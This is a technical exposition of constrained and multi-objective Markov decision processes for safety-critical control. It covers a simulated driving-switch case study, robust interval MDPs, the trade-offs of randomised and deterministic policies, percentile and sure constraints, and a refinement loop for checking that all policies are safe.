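Su and colleagues then ran the convex query's policy in the simulator and compared it with the agent alone and with the uniform mix. They had computed the policy for an average delay of 0.20 seconds but also tested it at other delays.

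| Average delay (s) | Time to collision, 10th percentile (s): no switch | Uniform mix | Convex query | Lane-departure probability: no switch | Uniform mix | Convex query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 17.3 | 0.0063 | 0.0368 | 0.0411 |
| 0.15 | 15.4 | 18.3 | 19.4 | 0.0354 | 0.0940 | 0.0996 |
| 0.20 | 14.5 | 21.6 | 23.7 | 0.1152 | 0.1695 | 0.1722 |
| 0.25 | 13.4 | 26.0 | 29.4 | 0.1923 | 0.2630 | 0.2680 |
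| 0.30 | 12.7 | 32.5 | 37.7 | 0.2849 | 0.3562 | 0.3567 |

At an average delay of 0.20 seconds, the policy raises the 10th percentile of the time to collision by 9.24 seconds and the median headway from 3.97 to 5.86 seconds. But the probability of a lane departure rises by 0.057, to about one and a half times its value without the switch. At 0.10 seconds, the switch does more harm than good, because lane departures become more than six times as likely and the time to collision gets slightly worse.

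According to Su and colleagues, the convex query gives a better trade-off than the uniform mix at every average delay except 0.10 seconds. That judgment depends on how much a designer cares about each measure. At all five delays, the query's policy has longer times to collision and longer headways than the uniform mix, but also more lane departures.

The simulated shares for this policy at 0.20 seconds are 0.0402, 0.2196 and 0.1722, all within 0.0007 of the model's 0.0400, 0.2189 and 0.1723. This agreement confirms that the model combines the settings correctly. It is little evidence about real roads, because the model's frequencies come from the same simulator.

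### How far this tests hard bounds

The case study shows that a designer can express a realistic switch as an MDP and get a usable policy from a convex query. It doesn't test a hard bound that limits the best trade-off, which is the feature that distinguishes the convex query from earlier methods. The reported query treats the second set of limits as a target to approach, and Robinson and Su's 2023 algorithm already solved nearly the same problem. Using the first set of limits as hard bounds wouldn't have changed the answer, because the point found satisfies them to the precision reported.

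Su and colleagues count avoiding lane departure among the hard objectives, so it would have been a natural choice for a hard bound. Setting the bound at 0.1152, the share that the agent achieves without a switch, would have made the query infeasible, because the lowest share for any policy in the model is 0.1639. The rule-based controllers act only on headway and time to collision, so no choice of settings can make up for their poor lane keeping.

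The designer could improve the controllers or add a fifth setting in which the switch never intervenes. Suppose the hard bound on lane departures is 0.15, and the switch draws one setting at the start of each run. If it never intervened in 42 per cent of runs and used C2 in the rest, it would just meet the bound, and the share of steps with a short time to collision would be about 0.06, compared with 0.1 for the agent alone. The bound would then be active, and a convex query could find the best policy within it.

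The delays in the experiment are also much more frequent than the rare events that motivate the switch. Even at the lowest cost, 1.8485, rule-based controllers perform about 85 per cent of the actions. If delays were rarer, the learned agent would drive most of the time, and the trade-offs could be quite different.

### Errors in the probabilities

All these results depend on 20 estimated probabilities. To see how much errors in these estimates matter, Su and colleagues changed the probabilities by 1.5 to 15 per cent and reran the convex query. For each size of change, they plot 40 results, apparently from raising and lowering each probability separately. These spread out as the changes grow, but the median of each measure stays close to its original value. They conclude that the results are stable.

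But the median is a weak test, because only four of the 20 probabilities directly determine how often the car leaves its lane. Errors in those four could matter a great deal without changing the median. For C2, the model specifies a 0.825 probability of being in lane. Lowering it by 15 per cent raises the lane-departure probability from 0.175 to 0.299.

If the assumed distribution of delays is wrong, all four takeover probabilities are wrong at once. The model also assumes that each delay is independent of the previous ones, but network congestion can cause several long delays in a row.

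Rerunning the query also doesn't show how the deployed policy will perform if the model is wrong, which is what a designer needs to know for safety. Suppose that, for the robot with three routes, route B's incident probability is 15 per cent higher than expected. A new query returns a new mixture, again with exactly 0.5 incidents per 100 missions. But the robot is using the original coin toss between B and C, which now has 0.575 incidents per 100 missions and breaks the bound.

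Estimating a small probability precisely takes a lot of data. Estimating a probability of 0.17 to within 15 per cent of its value, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 830 independent observations. A probability of 0.03 takes about 5,500, and route B's incident probability of 0.01 would take about 17,000. A simulation needs even more steps than this, because consecutive steps of one drive are not independent.

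Su and colleagues name three more rigorous methods and leave them for future work. Once the policy is fixed, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, which has transition probabilities but no choice of action. A designer can then compute how fast each result changes with each probability, derive a formula for the result in terms of the probabilities, or find the worst result when each probability may lie anywhere in an interval.

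### Planning for the worst case

The designer can also account for the uncertainty when choosing the policy by using an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities, such as 0.0085 to 0.0115 for an incident on route B. A policy meets a hard bound only if it does so for all probabilities in these ranges. The worst case on route B is 1.15 incidents per 100 missions, so the robot may take B in at most 0.5/1.15, or 43.5 per cent, of missions. Guarding against an error of 15 per cent in the incident probability raises the average delay from 2.5 to 2.7 minutes.

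For a single objective, value iteration only needs to be changed to evaluate each action using the least favourable probabilities within the intervals. To find them, it gives every next state its minimum probability, then assigns the remainder to the worst states first, up to their maximum. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* points out that the resulting value is a lower bound on the true one if the true probabilities lie within the intervals.

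The problem is harder with several objectives. Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, prove that deciding whether a policy meets several bounds in an interval MDP is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Some of the difficulty remains even if the probabilities are exact. A run may pass through several targets, so the model has to record which ones it has already reached, and the number of possible records doubles with each target. Hahn and colleagues adapt Forejt and colleagues' search so that the weighted-sum step assumes the least favourable probabilities. Each value iteration step remains efficient, but the whole search can take exponential time.

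The method was tested on a robot that must cross an area with obstacles, using a model with 204 states and four actions in each. One policy stays in open space and reaches the target with probability at least 0.95, travelling at most 50 units on average. Another goes through a narrow passage, which lowers the limit on average distance to 25 units but also lowers the guaranteed probability to 0.66. The results of 500 simulated runs of each policy were consistent with these bounds. The computations took only seconds.

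But the algorithm has a gap, because Hahn and colleagues evaluate all objectives with the probabilities that are worst for the weighted sum, and other probabilities may be worse for a single objective. Suppose route D leads either to 0.7 incidents and no delay or to no incidents and 0.6 minutes of delay, and almost any probability of each is possible. Route E always leads to no incidents and 1 minute of delay. The limits are 0.45 incidents and 0.45 minutes of delay.

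With equal weights, the search chooses D and records its value vector as about (0.7, 0), the worst case for the sum. With all the weight on incidents, it finds E, with (0, 1). Taking D in 60 per cent of missions and E in the rest then appears to give 0.42 incidents and 0.4 minutes, so the answer is "yes". But if D causes delays instead, the same policy takes 0.76 minutes on average. A designer can catch such errors by evaluating the final policy on each objective separately, using the probabilities that are worst for that objective. IntervalMDP.jl, a software package by Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti, handles reachability probabilities and discounted rewards for interval MDPs and can run on a graphics processor.

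Lagrange multipliers also become less reliable when the probabilities are uncertain. With known probabilities, the right penalty per incident gives the best delay within the robot's bound. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states and one uncertain probability in which no penalty achieves the best permitted value. The paper's alternative method works directly with the bounds instead of multipliers. In a grid world, it stayed within the bounds in the worst case, while a method that ignored the uncertainty could break them.

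This result depends on which policies are allowed. The policies in their example choose an action at random in each state, and Ma and colleagues note that earlier work found no such gap for a different class. The robot instead draws one policy at the start, which keeps the set of guaranteed value vectors convex. A mixture's worst case is never worse than the average of its policies' separate worst cases, so any point between two guaranteed value vectors is also guaranteed.

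### Errors that are linked

The interval method assumes that the least favourable probabilities can be different for every state and action, which the literature calls rectangular uncertainty. Grand-Clément explains that this assumption makes it possible to adapt the classical algorithms, whereas general uncertainty sets lose many of the properties that make ordinary MDPs easy to solve. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that policy iteration takes strongly polynomial time for one type of rectangular set and a single objective.

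The driving model doesn't fit the rectangularity assumption well. C1 and C2 have the same waiting time, so they should have the same takeover probability, and this probability should stay the same in all 40 steps. A rectangular model lets it vary between settings and between steps. The resulting guarantees are still valid but may be too cautious, because they cover combinations of probabilities that cannot occur.

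Requiring one consistent set of probabilities removes this excess caution but makes the computation much harder. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that when the probabilities are unknown but fixed, finding the best randomized policy that depends only on the current state and time is NP-hard, even with only two candidate models.

Sampling offers a compromise. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats the unknown parameters as random, with an unknown distribution, and uses scenario optimisation, which works with a finite sample of possible models. If a policy that the designer has already chosen meets the hard bounds in all of 299 independently sampled models, then with 95 per cent confidence it breaks them in at most 1 per cent of all such models. The samples can preserve the links between probabilities. For the driving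 agent, the designer could draw a different distribution of delays for each sample and derive all four takeover probabilities from it.

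## What a hard bound on an expected value guarantees

Even if every probability in the model is correct, a hard bound on an expected total limits only an average. The robot's coin toss between routes B and C meets the bound exactly, but half of the missions take route B, which has twice the permitted rate of incidents.

### The fleet and the single mission

For a large fleet, the average is often what matters. Suppose the robots complete 10,000 missions a year, with a new coin toss for each. The expected number of incidents is 50, with a standard deviation of about 7, so in about 95 per cent of years the number lies between 36 and 64. Over a million missions, the incident rate will very probably be within 3 per cent of the bound. By setting the bound, the designer accepted about 50 incidents a year. Always taking route C would add 250 hours of delay a year to reduce incidents further than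 the designer required.

But even across a fleet, the actual number of incidents exceeds the expected 50 in almost half of all years. To stay at or below 50 in 95 per cent of years, the designer would have to reduce the expected number to about 40. The robots would then take B in only 40 per cent of missions, and the average delay would rise from 2.5 to 2.8 minutes.

The robots also need a new draw for every mission. If the manufacturer tosses one coin and permanently installs the chosen route in all robots, the expected rate is still 0.5 per 100 missions, but the actual rate will be either 0 or 1.

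The case for the mixture is weaker if there is only one mission. The risk is 1 in 200 before the coin toss but 1 in 100 once the coin selects B. Fairness is a problem even for a fleet, because people who live along route B bear all the risk. After an accident, the operator would have to explain why the robot took B when route C, which carries no risk, was open.

Randomisation also has practical drawbacks. Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs*, point out that it makes behaviour harder to reproduce, which complicates debugging. It also suits product design badly, since every copy of a product should be the same. McMahan (2024), in *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. A fleet operator can avoid some of these problems by strictly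 alternating between B and C. This gives the same average as the coin toss and lets anyone check afterwards which route was due, but it doesn't help the people along route B.

For totals that can vary widely, such as delay or energy, a bound on the expected value guarantees even less about a single run. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative total with an expected value of at most u reaches ku with probability at most 1/k. An average delay of 2.5 minutes allows a 25-minute delay in one mission out of ten if the other nine have no delay.

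### Drawing the policy correctly

Even the bound on the average holds only if the controller draws one policy at the start of each run and follows it throughout. Su and colleagues write the result of a convex query as a weighted sum of policies, which a reader could mistake for an average of the action probabilities in each state.

A model with two states shows that drawing a policy once at the start can earn a different average reward from randomizing in each state. In the first state, action a leads to the second state and action b ends the run with a reward of 0. In the second state, action a earns 1, action b earns 0, and both end the run. Policy 1 always plays a and earns 1. Policy 2 always plays b and earns 0. A mixed policy that draws one of the two at the start, each with probability 1/2, earns 0.5 on average. If the controller instead tosses a fair coin in each state to choose the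 action, it earns 1 only when it gets a twice, so its average is 0.25.

The same mistake can be dangerous if playing action b in the second state causes an incident. Neither policy does this, but the state-by-state average does it in a quarter of all runs. The average gives policy 2's choice in the second state a weight of one half, although policy 2 never reaches that state. The memoryless policy computed from the expected visit counts avoids the incident, because it plays action a with probability 1/2 at the start and with probability 1 in the second state.

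A long search may return a mixture of dozens of policies, but with m objectives, at most m + 1 of them are needed to achieve the same value vector. The driving agent has four objectives, so it needs at most five policies. If more than m + 1 value vectors vᵢ have positive weights, there are numbers cᵢ, not all zero, such that Σcᵢ = 0 and Σcᵢvᵢ = 0. Adding the same multiple of each cᵢ to the weight of vᵢ changes neither the sum of the weights nor the mixture's value vector. The designer can increase this multiple until some weight reaches zero, drop that policy, and repeat until at most m + 1 remain.

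Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, prove a much more general version. If the expected payoffs are finite under every policy, a mixture of at most m + 1 deterministic policies achieves any value vector that some policy achieves. The payoffs don't have to be sums of rewards, and the region doesn't have to be a polytope, but the deterministic policies may need memory. In their example, a commuter can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike. The commuter wants to arrive within 40 time units with a probability above 90 per cent, and to take less than 27 on average. No deterministic policy meets both goals, but a suitable mixture of "always wait for the train" and "try the train twice, then cycle" does.

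### The price of a deterministic policy

Without randomisation, the robot has to take route C, and its delay rises from 2.5 to 4 minutes. In general, Delgrange and colleagues prove that deciding whether some deterministic memoryless policy meets given bounds is NP-complete, even with two objectives. One can check a proposed policy quickly, but there is no polynomial-time method for finding one unless P = NP. Their proof uses the subset sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target.

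For the numbers 3, 5 and 8 and the target 11, the corresponding MDP first moves at random to one of three states, with probabilities 3/16, 5/16 and 8/16. In each state the controller chooses between goal 1 and goal 2. The bounds require goal 1 with probability at least 11/16 and goal 2 with probability at least 5/16. These add up to 1, so both bounds must hold with equality. A deterministic policy therefore has to choose goal 1 in states whose numbers add up to 11, here 3 and 8. A randomised policy can meet the bounds by choosing goal 1 with probability 11/16 in every state.

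To find deterministic policies in practice, Delgrange and colleagues add yes-or-no variables to the flow program. For each state s and action a, a variable x(s,a) is 1 if the policy takes a in s and 0 otherwise. The new conditions are

- Σ_a x(s,a) = 1 for every state s,
- y(s,a) ≤ V(s) · x(s,a) for every state s and action a,

where y(s,a) is the expected visit count and V(s) is an upper limit on the visits to s. The second condition forces the count of every rejected action to zero. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and the others need not be.

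Solvers usually start by dropping the whole-number requirement. For the robot, this gives the old answer of 2.5 minutes, with x(B) = x(C) = 0.5. The solver then tries x(B) = 1, which breaks the bound, and x(B) = 0, which allows A in an eighth of missions and gives 3.5 minutes. It splits this second case into x(A) = 1, which breaks the bound, and x(A) = 0, which leaves route C with 4 minutes. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

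This encoding requires all objectives to be total rewards. If different objectives stop accumulating reward at different goals, a larger encoding computes a separate expected value for each objective in each state. It also needs extra conditions to detect loops in which a run could stay forever, because with such loops the equations for the expected values may have several solutions. The smaller encoding was faster on almost every benchmark.

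Delgrange and colleagues used Storm and the solver Gurobi to approximate the Pareto curves of deterministic memoryless policies for 13 benchmarks. Weighted sums alone can miss policies on these curves, so the search also divides the space of value vectors into smaller regions and solves an optimization problem for each. The table gives some of the running times under a two-hour limit, with precision expressed as a share of each objective's range.

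| Model | States | Objectives | Precision 1% | Precision 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone planning | about 200,000 | 2 | 400 s | 5,799 s |
| Drone planning | about 400,000 | 2 | 3,546 s | timeout |
| Team formation | 1,847 | 2 | 2 s | 2 s |
| Team formation | 1,847 | 3 | 165 s | 166 s |
| Polling | 990 | 2 | 299 s | timeout |
| Job scheduling | 117 | 3 | 2,042 s | timeout |

The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, since a scheduling model with 117 states takes longer than a drone model with 200,000. Many of these models have more than 10^10,000 deterministic memoryless policies, so trying them one at a time is infeasible.

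### Memory instead of coin tosses

A deterministic policy with memory can sometimes use the environment's randomness instead of a coin toss. Suppose route B is closed on half of all attempts, and the robot notices a closure at once and loses no time. The robot tries B and takes C if B is closed. This policy has 0.5 incidents per 100 missions and a delay of 2.5 minutes, the same as the coin toss. It needs memory only to record that it has already tried B.

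Other mixtures need more memory. If the robot tries B up to k times before it takes C, it takes C with probability 1/2ᵏ, but it has to count to k. In a similar example, Delgrange and colleagues show that a deterministic policy needs k memory states to achieve the point (1/2ᵏ, 1 − 1/2ᵏ), so the memory needed to replace a single random choice can be arbitrarily large. To search for policies with a fixed amount of memory, they add the memory to the states of the MDP and solve the same mixed-integer program. In one benchmark, policies with just two memory states and a single switch between them achieved clearly better trade-offs than memoryless policies.

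McMahan gives up exact optimality instead. The method covers problems with a fixed number of steps and one hard bound. It returns a deterministic policy, possibly with memory, that meets the bound exactly and has a value close to the best possible. The running time is polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε. Whether this was possible had been an open question for nearly 25 years.

The method reverses the roles of the bound and the objective. It looks for the policy with the lowest cost among those that reach a demanded value, and it stores this demand in the state. When the controller takes an action, it commits to a new demand for each possible next state. If the current demand is v, the immediate reward is r and the next states have probabilities p(t), the new demands v(t) must satisfy

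r + Σ_t p(t) · v(t) ≥ v.

For example, a controller that has to earn 3 on average may commit to earning 2 in one of two equally likely next states and 4 in the other. Choosing the amounts that minimize cost is as hard as the knapsack problem, which is packing the most valuable items within a weight limit. But as there, rounding the values makes a good approximation quick to compute. The costs are not rounded, so the policy never exceeds the bound.

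With two or more hard bounds, finding even one deterministic policy that meets them is NP-hard, so no such approximation exists unless P = NP.

### Limits on every run

A designer can apply the limit to every run instead of to the average. This suits quantities the controller can manage, such as battery charge or working time, better than it suits rare accidents. A single mission has either no incident or one, so a limit of 0.5 incidents on every run rules out incidents entirely and leaves only route C.

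When a quantity can go down as well as up, a limit on it can apply only to the final total or at every moment. A robot that starts with 10 units of charge, uses 12 and then gains 5 would end with 3, which meets a requirement that the final charge not be negative, but it would have run out of power on the way. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies the stricter version, in which the total cost so far must stay within the budget at every moment with probability 1.

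The standard way to keep every run within a cost budget is to record the accumulated cost in the state. One removes every action that might exceed the budget, then repeatedly removes every action that might lead to a state with no actions left, until nothing changes. If the costs are whole numbers and the run has a fixed number of steps, the result is a finite MDP in which every policy respects the budget. Its achievable region is again a convex polytope, so convex queries work on it unchanged. For a single objective, a deterministic policy is enough, as in any ordinary MDP, and the only memory it needs is the cost so far.

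The difficulty is the number of states. A battery with 1,000 levels makes the model up to 1,000 times larger, and each further digit of precision multiplies that factor by ten. McMahan and Zhu show that even approximating the best policy is NP-hard in general, but their method is efficient when the costs have few digits. McMahan's later method approximates the best policy in polynomial time if there is only one such budget.

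### Limits on how often a run may exceed a value

A percentile bound requires a total to stay within a limit v with probability at least α, which places it between a bound on the average and a limit on every run. Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014) study lists of such bounds in *Percentile Queries in Multi-Dimensional Markov Decision Processes*. For example, a designer might require the robot to arrive within 1 minute of the ideal time in at least 60 per cent of missions. This is impossible with at most 0.5 incidents per 100 missions, because the robot can then take the two faster routes in at most half of its missions. The designer couldn't tell this from the average delay of 2.5 minutes.

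The percentile ranks in Su and colleagues' driving model are simpler because they count steps rather than runs. A time to collision below the threshold counts as soon as it occurs, so nothing has to accumulate. But the ranks are also less informative about a single drive. A share of 4 per cent could mean that every drive has a few dangerous steps or that 4 per cent of drives are dangerous throughout.

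For accumulated totals that never decrease, Randour and colleagues record each total in the state, as for a battery. They stop counting just above the largest limit, v, because how far a run exceeds it doesn't matter. A run then meets a bound if it reaches its destination with the recorded total within the limit, so every percentile bound becomes a bound on the probability of reaching a set of states. With d totals, the new model has up to (v + 2)^d times as many states as the original. A model with 10,000 states and a limit of 300 seconds on one total grows to about 3 million states. Adding a second total with the same limit raises the number to 912 million.

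The computation takes time polynomial in the size of the original model but exponential in the number of bounds and totals. The problem is PSPACE-hard even with one bound. If some rewards are positive and others negative, no algorithm can solve the problem in general, even with only four totals. The proof uses the totals to store the counters of a simple computer program, and a suitable policy exists exactly when the program never halts.

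Randour and colleagues' bounds apply to each total separately. A policy that stays within the time limit in 95 per cent of runs and within the energy limit in 95 per cent of runs may therefore exceed one or the other in 10 per cent of runs.

The region is a convex polytope if the designer fixes the limits and treats the probabilities as objectives, because these are probabilities of reaching sets of states in a finite MDP. A convex query can then use them like any other objectives. Convexity can fail if the designer instead fixes the probabilities and treats the limits as objectives. For example, the shortest delay limit that the robot meets in at least 60 per cent of missions is 1 minute for route B and 4 minutes for route C. For an even mixture of the two routes, it is 4 minutes rather than the average of 2.5.

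### Combining sure, percentile and expected requirements

Many systems need several kinds of guarantee at once. *Multi-weighted Markov Decision Processes with Reachability Objectives* (Bouyer, González and colleagues, 2018) describes the charging of electric vehicles. The schedule must finish on every run, deliver enough energy with probability at least 1 − ε for ε as small as possible, and keep the expected ageing of the local transformer below a limit.

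Looking only N steps ahead gives upper and lower bounds on the threshold above which ε is achievable. Both are minimum probabilities over the policies that meet the limit on ageing. The upper bound is the minimum probability that, after N steps, a run has either finished with too little energy or not finished. Any ε above it is achievable. The lower bound counts only runs that have finished with too little energy, and no ε below it is achievable. In some cases the two bounds converge as N grows, but this may not settle whether the value they converge to is achievable. The problem is PSPACE-hard even without the limit on ageing.

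Unlike a requirement that must hold with probability 1, a sure requirement also covers runs of probability zero. Suppose the robot waits at a crossing that becomes clear with probability 1/2 in each minute. Crossing is safe when the way is clear and otherwise causes an incident with probability 0.01. If the robot waits as long as necessary, it has no incidents and arrives with probability 1. But it does not surely arrive, because in one possible run, of probability zero, it waits forever. If it waits for at most n minutes and then crosses anyway, it surely arrives and averages 1/2ⁿ incidents per 100 missions. A robot that must surely arrive can therefore meet any positive limit on expected incidents, but not a limit of zero.

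In this example the achievable region is still convex, but it is not a polytope because part of its boundary is missing. Berthon, Katoen and Winkler (2024), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sure Parity and Multiple Reachability Objectives*, show how general this is when a sure requirement on the whole infinite run is combined with lower limits on the probabilities of reaching several final states. If the sure requirement can be met from every state, it excludes no point in the interior of the region, because the controller can follow a policy that ignores the requirement for a long but limited time, then switch to one that fulfils it.

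Some points on the boundary are achievable and others are not. Berthon and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for telling them apart. If every probability must strictly exceed its limit, only the interior matters. The problem is then in both NP and coNP, so every answer, yes or no, has a short proof.

If the achievable region is missing boundary points, a convex query may have no best policy, only policies that come arbitrarily close to the optimal value. The designer can make the region a polytope again by setting a maximum waiting time and adding a counter to the state.

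### Limits on the remaining risk

None of these requirements fully addresses the objection that the robot knowingly takes a route with twice the permitted risk. A designer can instead limit the risk that remains at each point of the run. If the model has a separate state for route B, the remaining risk in that state is 1 incident per 100 missions, so a limit of 0.5 in every state the robot reaches excludes the coin toss and leaves only route C.

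A softer version would require the remaining risk to stay within 0.5 in at least 90 per cent of missions, but this would limit only how often the risk exceeds 0.5, not by how much. The fastest policy that also meets the original bound therefore takes route A, the most dangerous one, in 10 per cent of missions and C in the rest. It has 0.4 incidents per 100 missions and a delay of 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.7 minutes if B replaced A.

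Ohlmann, Hamel-de le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, give an example in which the policy with the least total risk fails such a requirement. The controller must, with probability at least 7/12, stay in states from which it avoids an accident with probability at least 7/12. The policy with the least total risk avoids the accident with probability 3/4, but it fails the requirement because half of its runs pass through a state where the chance of avoiding the accident is only 1/2. Another policy avoids the accident with probability 2/3 but meets the requirement, because the accident becomes impossible in two thirds of its runs and certain only in the rest.

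It is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide all safety requirements with such nested probabilities when policies may use randomisation and memory. Ohlmann and colleagues use a form of value iteration to solve the problem for a restricted class that includes this example. Their method finds a suitable policy whenever some policy would still meet the requirement if every probability limit were slightly stricter.

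## Checking that every policy is safe

In the problems so far, the designer chooses the policy. But sometimes another party, such as a user, a supplier's software or an attacker, chooses it. The designer then has to check that every policy is safe, not just find one good policy.

Bao and colleagues study this problem for missions that can fail in several ways, such as a collision, a fall or a loss of communication. A policy's value vector p lists the probability of each failure. The designer specifies a safe region S, a convex set of acceptable vectors. If S contains a vector, it also contains every vector with lower failure probabilities.

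### Intersection and containment

An achievability query tests whether the achievable region and the set S of acceptable vectors have a point in common. The new problem is to test whether S contains the whole achievable region. The two tests can give different answers. Suppose the three-route robot is safe if x² + y² ≤ θ, where x is the number of incidents per 100 missions and y is the delay in minutes. Some policy is safe if θ is at least 2, because route B has the value vector (1, 1). Every policy is safe only if θ is at least 16, because of routes A and C.

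*Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) addresses the designer's version of the problem, in which one suitable policy is enough. In the paper's example, a robot moves along a line. A fast step covers two units and fails with probability 0.3, while a slow step covers one unit and fails with probability 0.05. If the goal is five units away, the best policy reaches it with probability 0.86. If a hostile party controls the speed, the guaranteed probability is only 0.49, which results from always moving fast.

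Mixed policies often gave the best answer to a convex query, but they don't affect whether S contains the achievable region. Because S is convex, if it contains the value vectors of two policies, it also contains all their mixtures. So it is enough to check the corners of the achievable region, but there can be far too many to list.

If S has only a few flat sides, the designer can check each side without finding the corners. For each side w·p ≤ c, one weighted-sum step finds the largest value of w·p that any policy attains. Every policy is safe if and only if none of these values exceeds its limit c. Checking separate limits on ten failure probabilities takes ten weighted-sum steps. A curved safe region has no finite list of sides, so a search has to choose which directions to test.

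### The refinement loop

Watanabe and Unno introduced a loop for such cases in *Automated Safety Verification of Posterior Distributions of Probabilistic Programs* (2026). The loop keeps an outer approximation U of the achievable region and refines U where it extends beyond S. Bao and colleagues' version for finite MDPs runs as follows.

1. Let U be the set of all vectors of non-negative probabilities that add up to at most 1.
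2. If every corner of U is in S, answer "safe".
3. Otherwise choose non-negative weights w that add up to 1.
4. Carry out a weighted-sum step. It returns an upper bound u on w·p for all policies, and a vector that some policy equals or exceeds in every entry.
5. If this vector is outside S, answer "unsafe".
6. Add the half-space w·p ≤ u to U and return to step 2.

The answer "safe" is correct because U contains the achievable region, and S, being convex, contains all of U if it contains every corner of U. The answer "unsafe" is correct because the policy in step 4 has failure probabilities at least as high as the corresponding entries of the vector outside S. The loop needs only a certified upper bound u, not the exact maximum, and interval iteration can supply this bound.

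Watanabe and Unno designed the loop for programs with infinitely many states, and their version never returns "unsafe". Bao and colleagues added that result, which is straightforward to do for finite MDPs.

### An example with two kinds of failure

In Bao and colleagues' example, a user chooses one of two actions. The first leads to each of two failures with probability 0.005, and the second leads to them with probabilities 0.009 and 0.001, so the system succeeds with probability 0.99 either way. The system runs twice, independently and under the same policy, and the probability that both runs end in the same failure must be at most θ. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the two failures in a single run, this probability is p₁² + p₂², so the safe region is a quarter disc with radius √θ.

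The first action gives 0.00005 and the second 0.000082. Every policy is therefore safe if θ is at least 0.000082. The loop has to establish this from weighted sums.

Suppose first that θ = 0.0001. With weights (1/2, 1/2), both actions have a weighted sum of 0.005, so the first half-space is p₁ + p₂ ≤ 0.01. The outer approximation is now a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). At the last two corners, p₁² + p₂² equals θ, so a single weighted-sum step proves that every policy is safe.

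If θ = 0.00009, these two corners are outside the safe region. The weights (1, 0) give the half-space p₁ ≤ 0.009, and (0, 1) gives p₂ ≤ 0.005. The new corners are (0.009, 0), (0.009, 0.001), (0.005, 0.005) and (0, 0.005). The largest value of p₁² + p₂² among them is 0.000082, which is below θ, so three weighted-sum steps prove that every policy is safe.

If θ = 0.00006, the second action is a counterexample. The two actions tie under equal weights, so the solver may miss the counterexample by returning the first action, which is safe. With weights (1, 0), the solver then selects the second action, and the loop returns "unsafe".

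The choice of weights also affects how long a proof of safety takes. For θ = 0.00009, the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6) are enough, because they give the corners (0.0094, 0), (0.0082, 0.0029) and (0, 0.0083), all of which are safe. A designer doesn't know the achievable region in advance, so the loop needs a rule that picks good weights using only U and S.

### Support functions and the normalised gap

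Bao and colleagues compare the two sets by their support functions. The support function of a set U gives the largest weighted sum over the set for any weights w:

h_U(w) = max w·x over all x in U.

A weighted-sum step computes the support function of the achievable region in one direction. For the quarter disc, the support function is h_S(w) = √θ · √(w₁² + w₂²).

The safe region contains U if and only if h_U(w) ≤ h_S(w) for all non-negative weights that add up to 1. If S contains U, the inequality is immediate. Conversely, suppose that some point x of U is outside S, and let q be the point of S nearest to x. No entry of q exceeds the matching entry of x, because lowering it would keep q in S and bring it nearer to x. The entries of x − q are therefore non-negative, and dividing them by their sum gives weights w. No point of S has a larger weighted sum than q, so

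h_S(w) = w·q < w·x ≤ h_U(w).

The same comparison explains why checking only equal weights could miss the counterexample for θ = 0.00006. With equal weights, h_S is 0.0055, and no policy has a weighted sum above 0.005. With weights (1, 0), h_S is 0.0077, and the second action exceeds it, reaching 0.009.

The gap h_U(w) − h_S(w) measures how far U extends beyond S in direction w. To compare directions, the designer chooses an error unit E, a convex set that defines what counts as an error of size 1. The score of a direction is the normalised gap

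(h_U(w) − h_S(w)) / h_E(w).

Bao and colleagues prove that the largest score, if it is positive, is the smallest ε for which U lies inside the enlarged region S + εE, the set of all sums of a point of S and ε times a point of E. Their proof uses the support function of S + εE, which is h_S + εh_E because support functions add. The enlarged region contains U exactly when h_U ≤ h_S + εh_E in every direction, which means that no score exceeds ε.

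### Three rules for choosing directions

Each choice of E gives a rule that selects the direction with the largest score.

- The Euclidean rule takes E to be the non-negative vectors of length at most 1. The largest score is the ordinary distance from S to the farthest point of U. Watanabe and Unno use this rule.
- The cube rule takes E to be the vectors with all entries between 0 and 1. The largest score is then the increase that the designer would have to allow in every failure probability.
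- The gauge rule takes E to be S itself, so the largest score is the proportion by which S would have to grow. It requires that S does not force any failure probability to be exactly zero.

Each of the three rules picks the corner x* of U that is farthest from S by its own measure of distance. It then finds a matching point q* on the boundary of S and uses weights perpendicular to the boundary at q*. Bao and colleagues give an example with the safe region p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1/4 and an outer approximation that allows p₁ up to 3/4 and p₂ up to 1/4. The farthest corner is (3/4, 1/4) under every rule, but the weights differ.

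| Rule | Matching point q* | Largest score | Next weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | (1/4, 0) | 0.56 | (2/3, 1/3) |
| Cube | (1/4, 0) | 0.5 | (1, 0) |
| Gauge | (3/16, 1/16) | 3 | (1/2, 1/2) |

The Euclidean rule uses the difference between the corner and the nearest safe point, (1/2, 1/4), scaled to add up to 1. The cube rule lowers both entries of the corner by the same amount, but never below zero, until the point is safe. The required reduction is 1/2, and only the first entry falls by that much, so it receives all the weight. The gauge rule divides the corner by 4, which brings it to the boundary, and uses the weights of the side it reaches.

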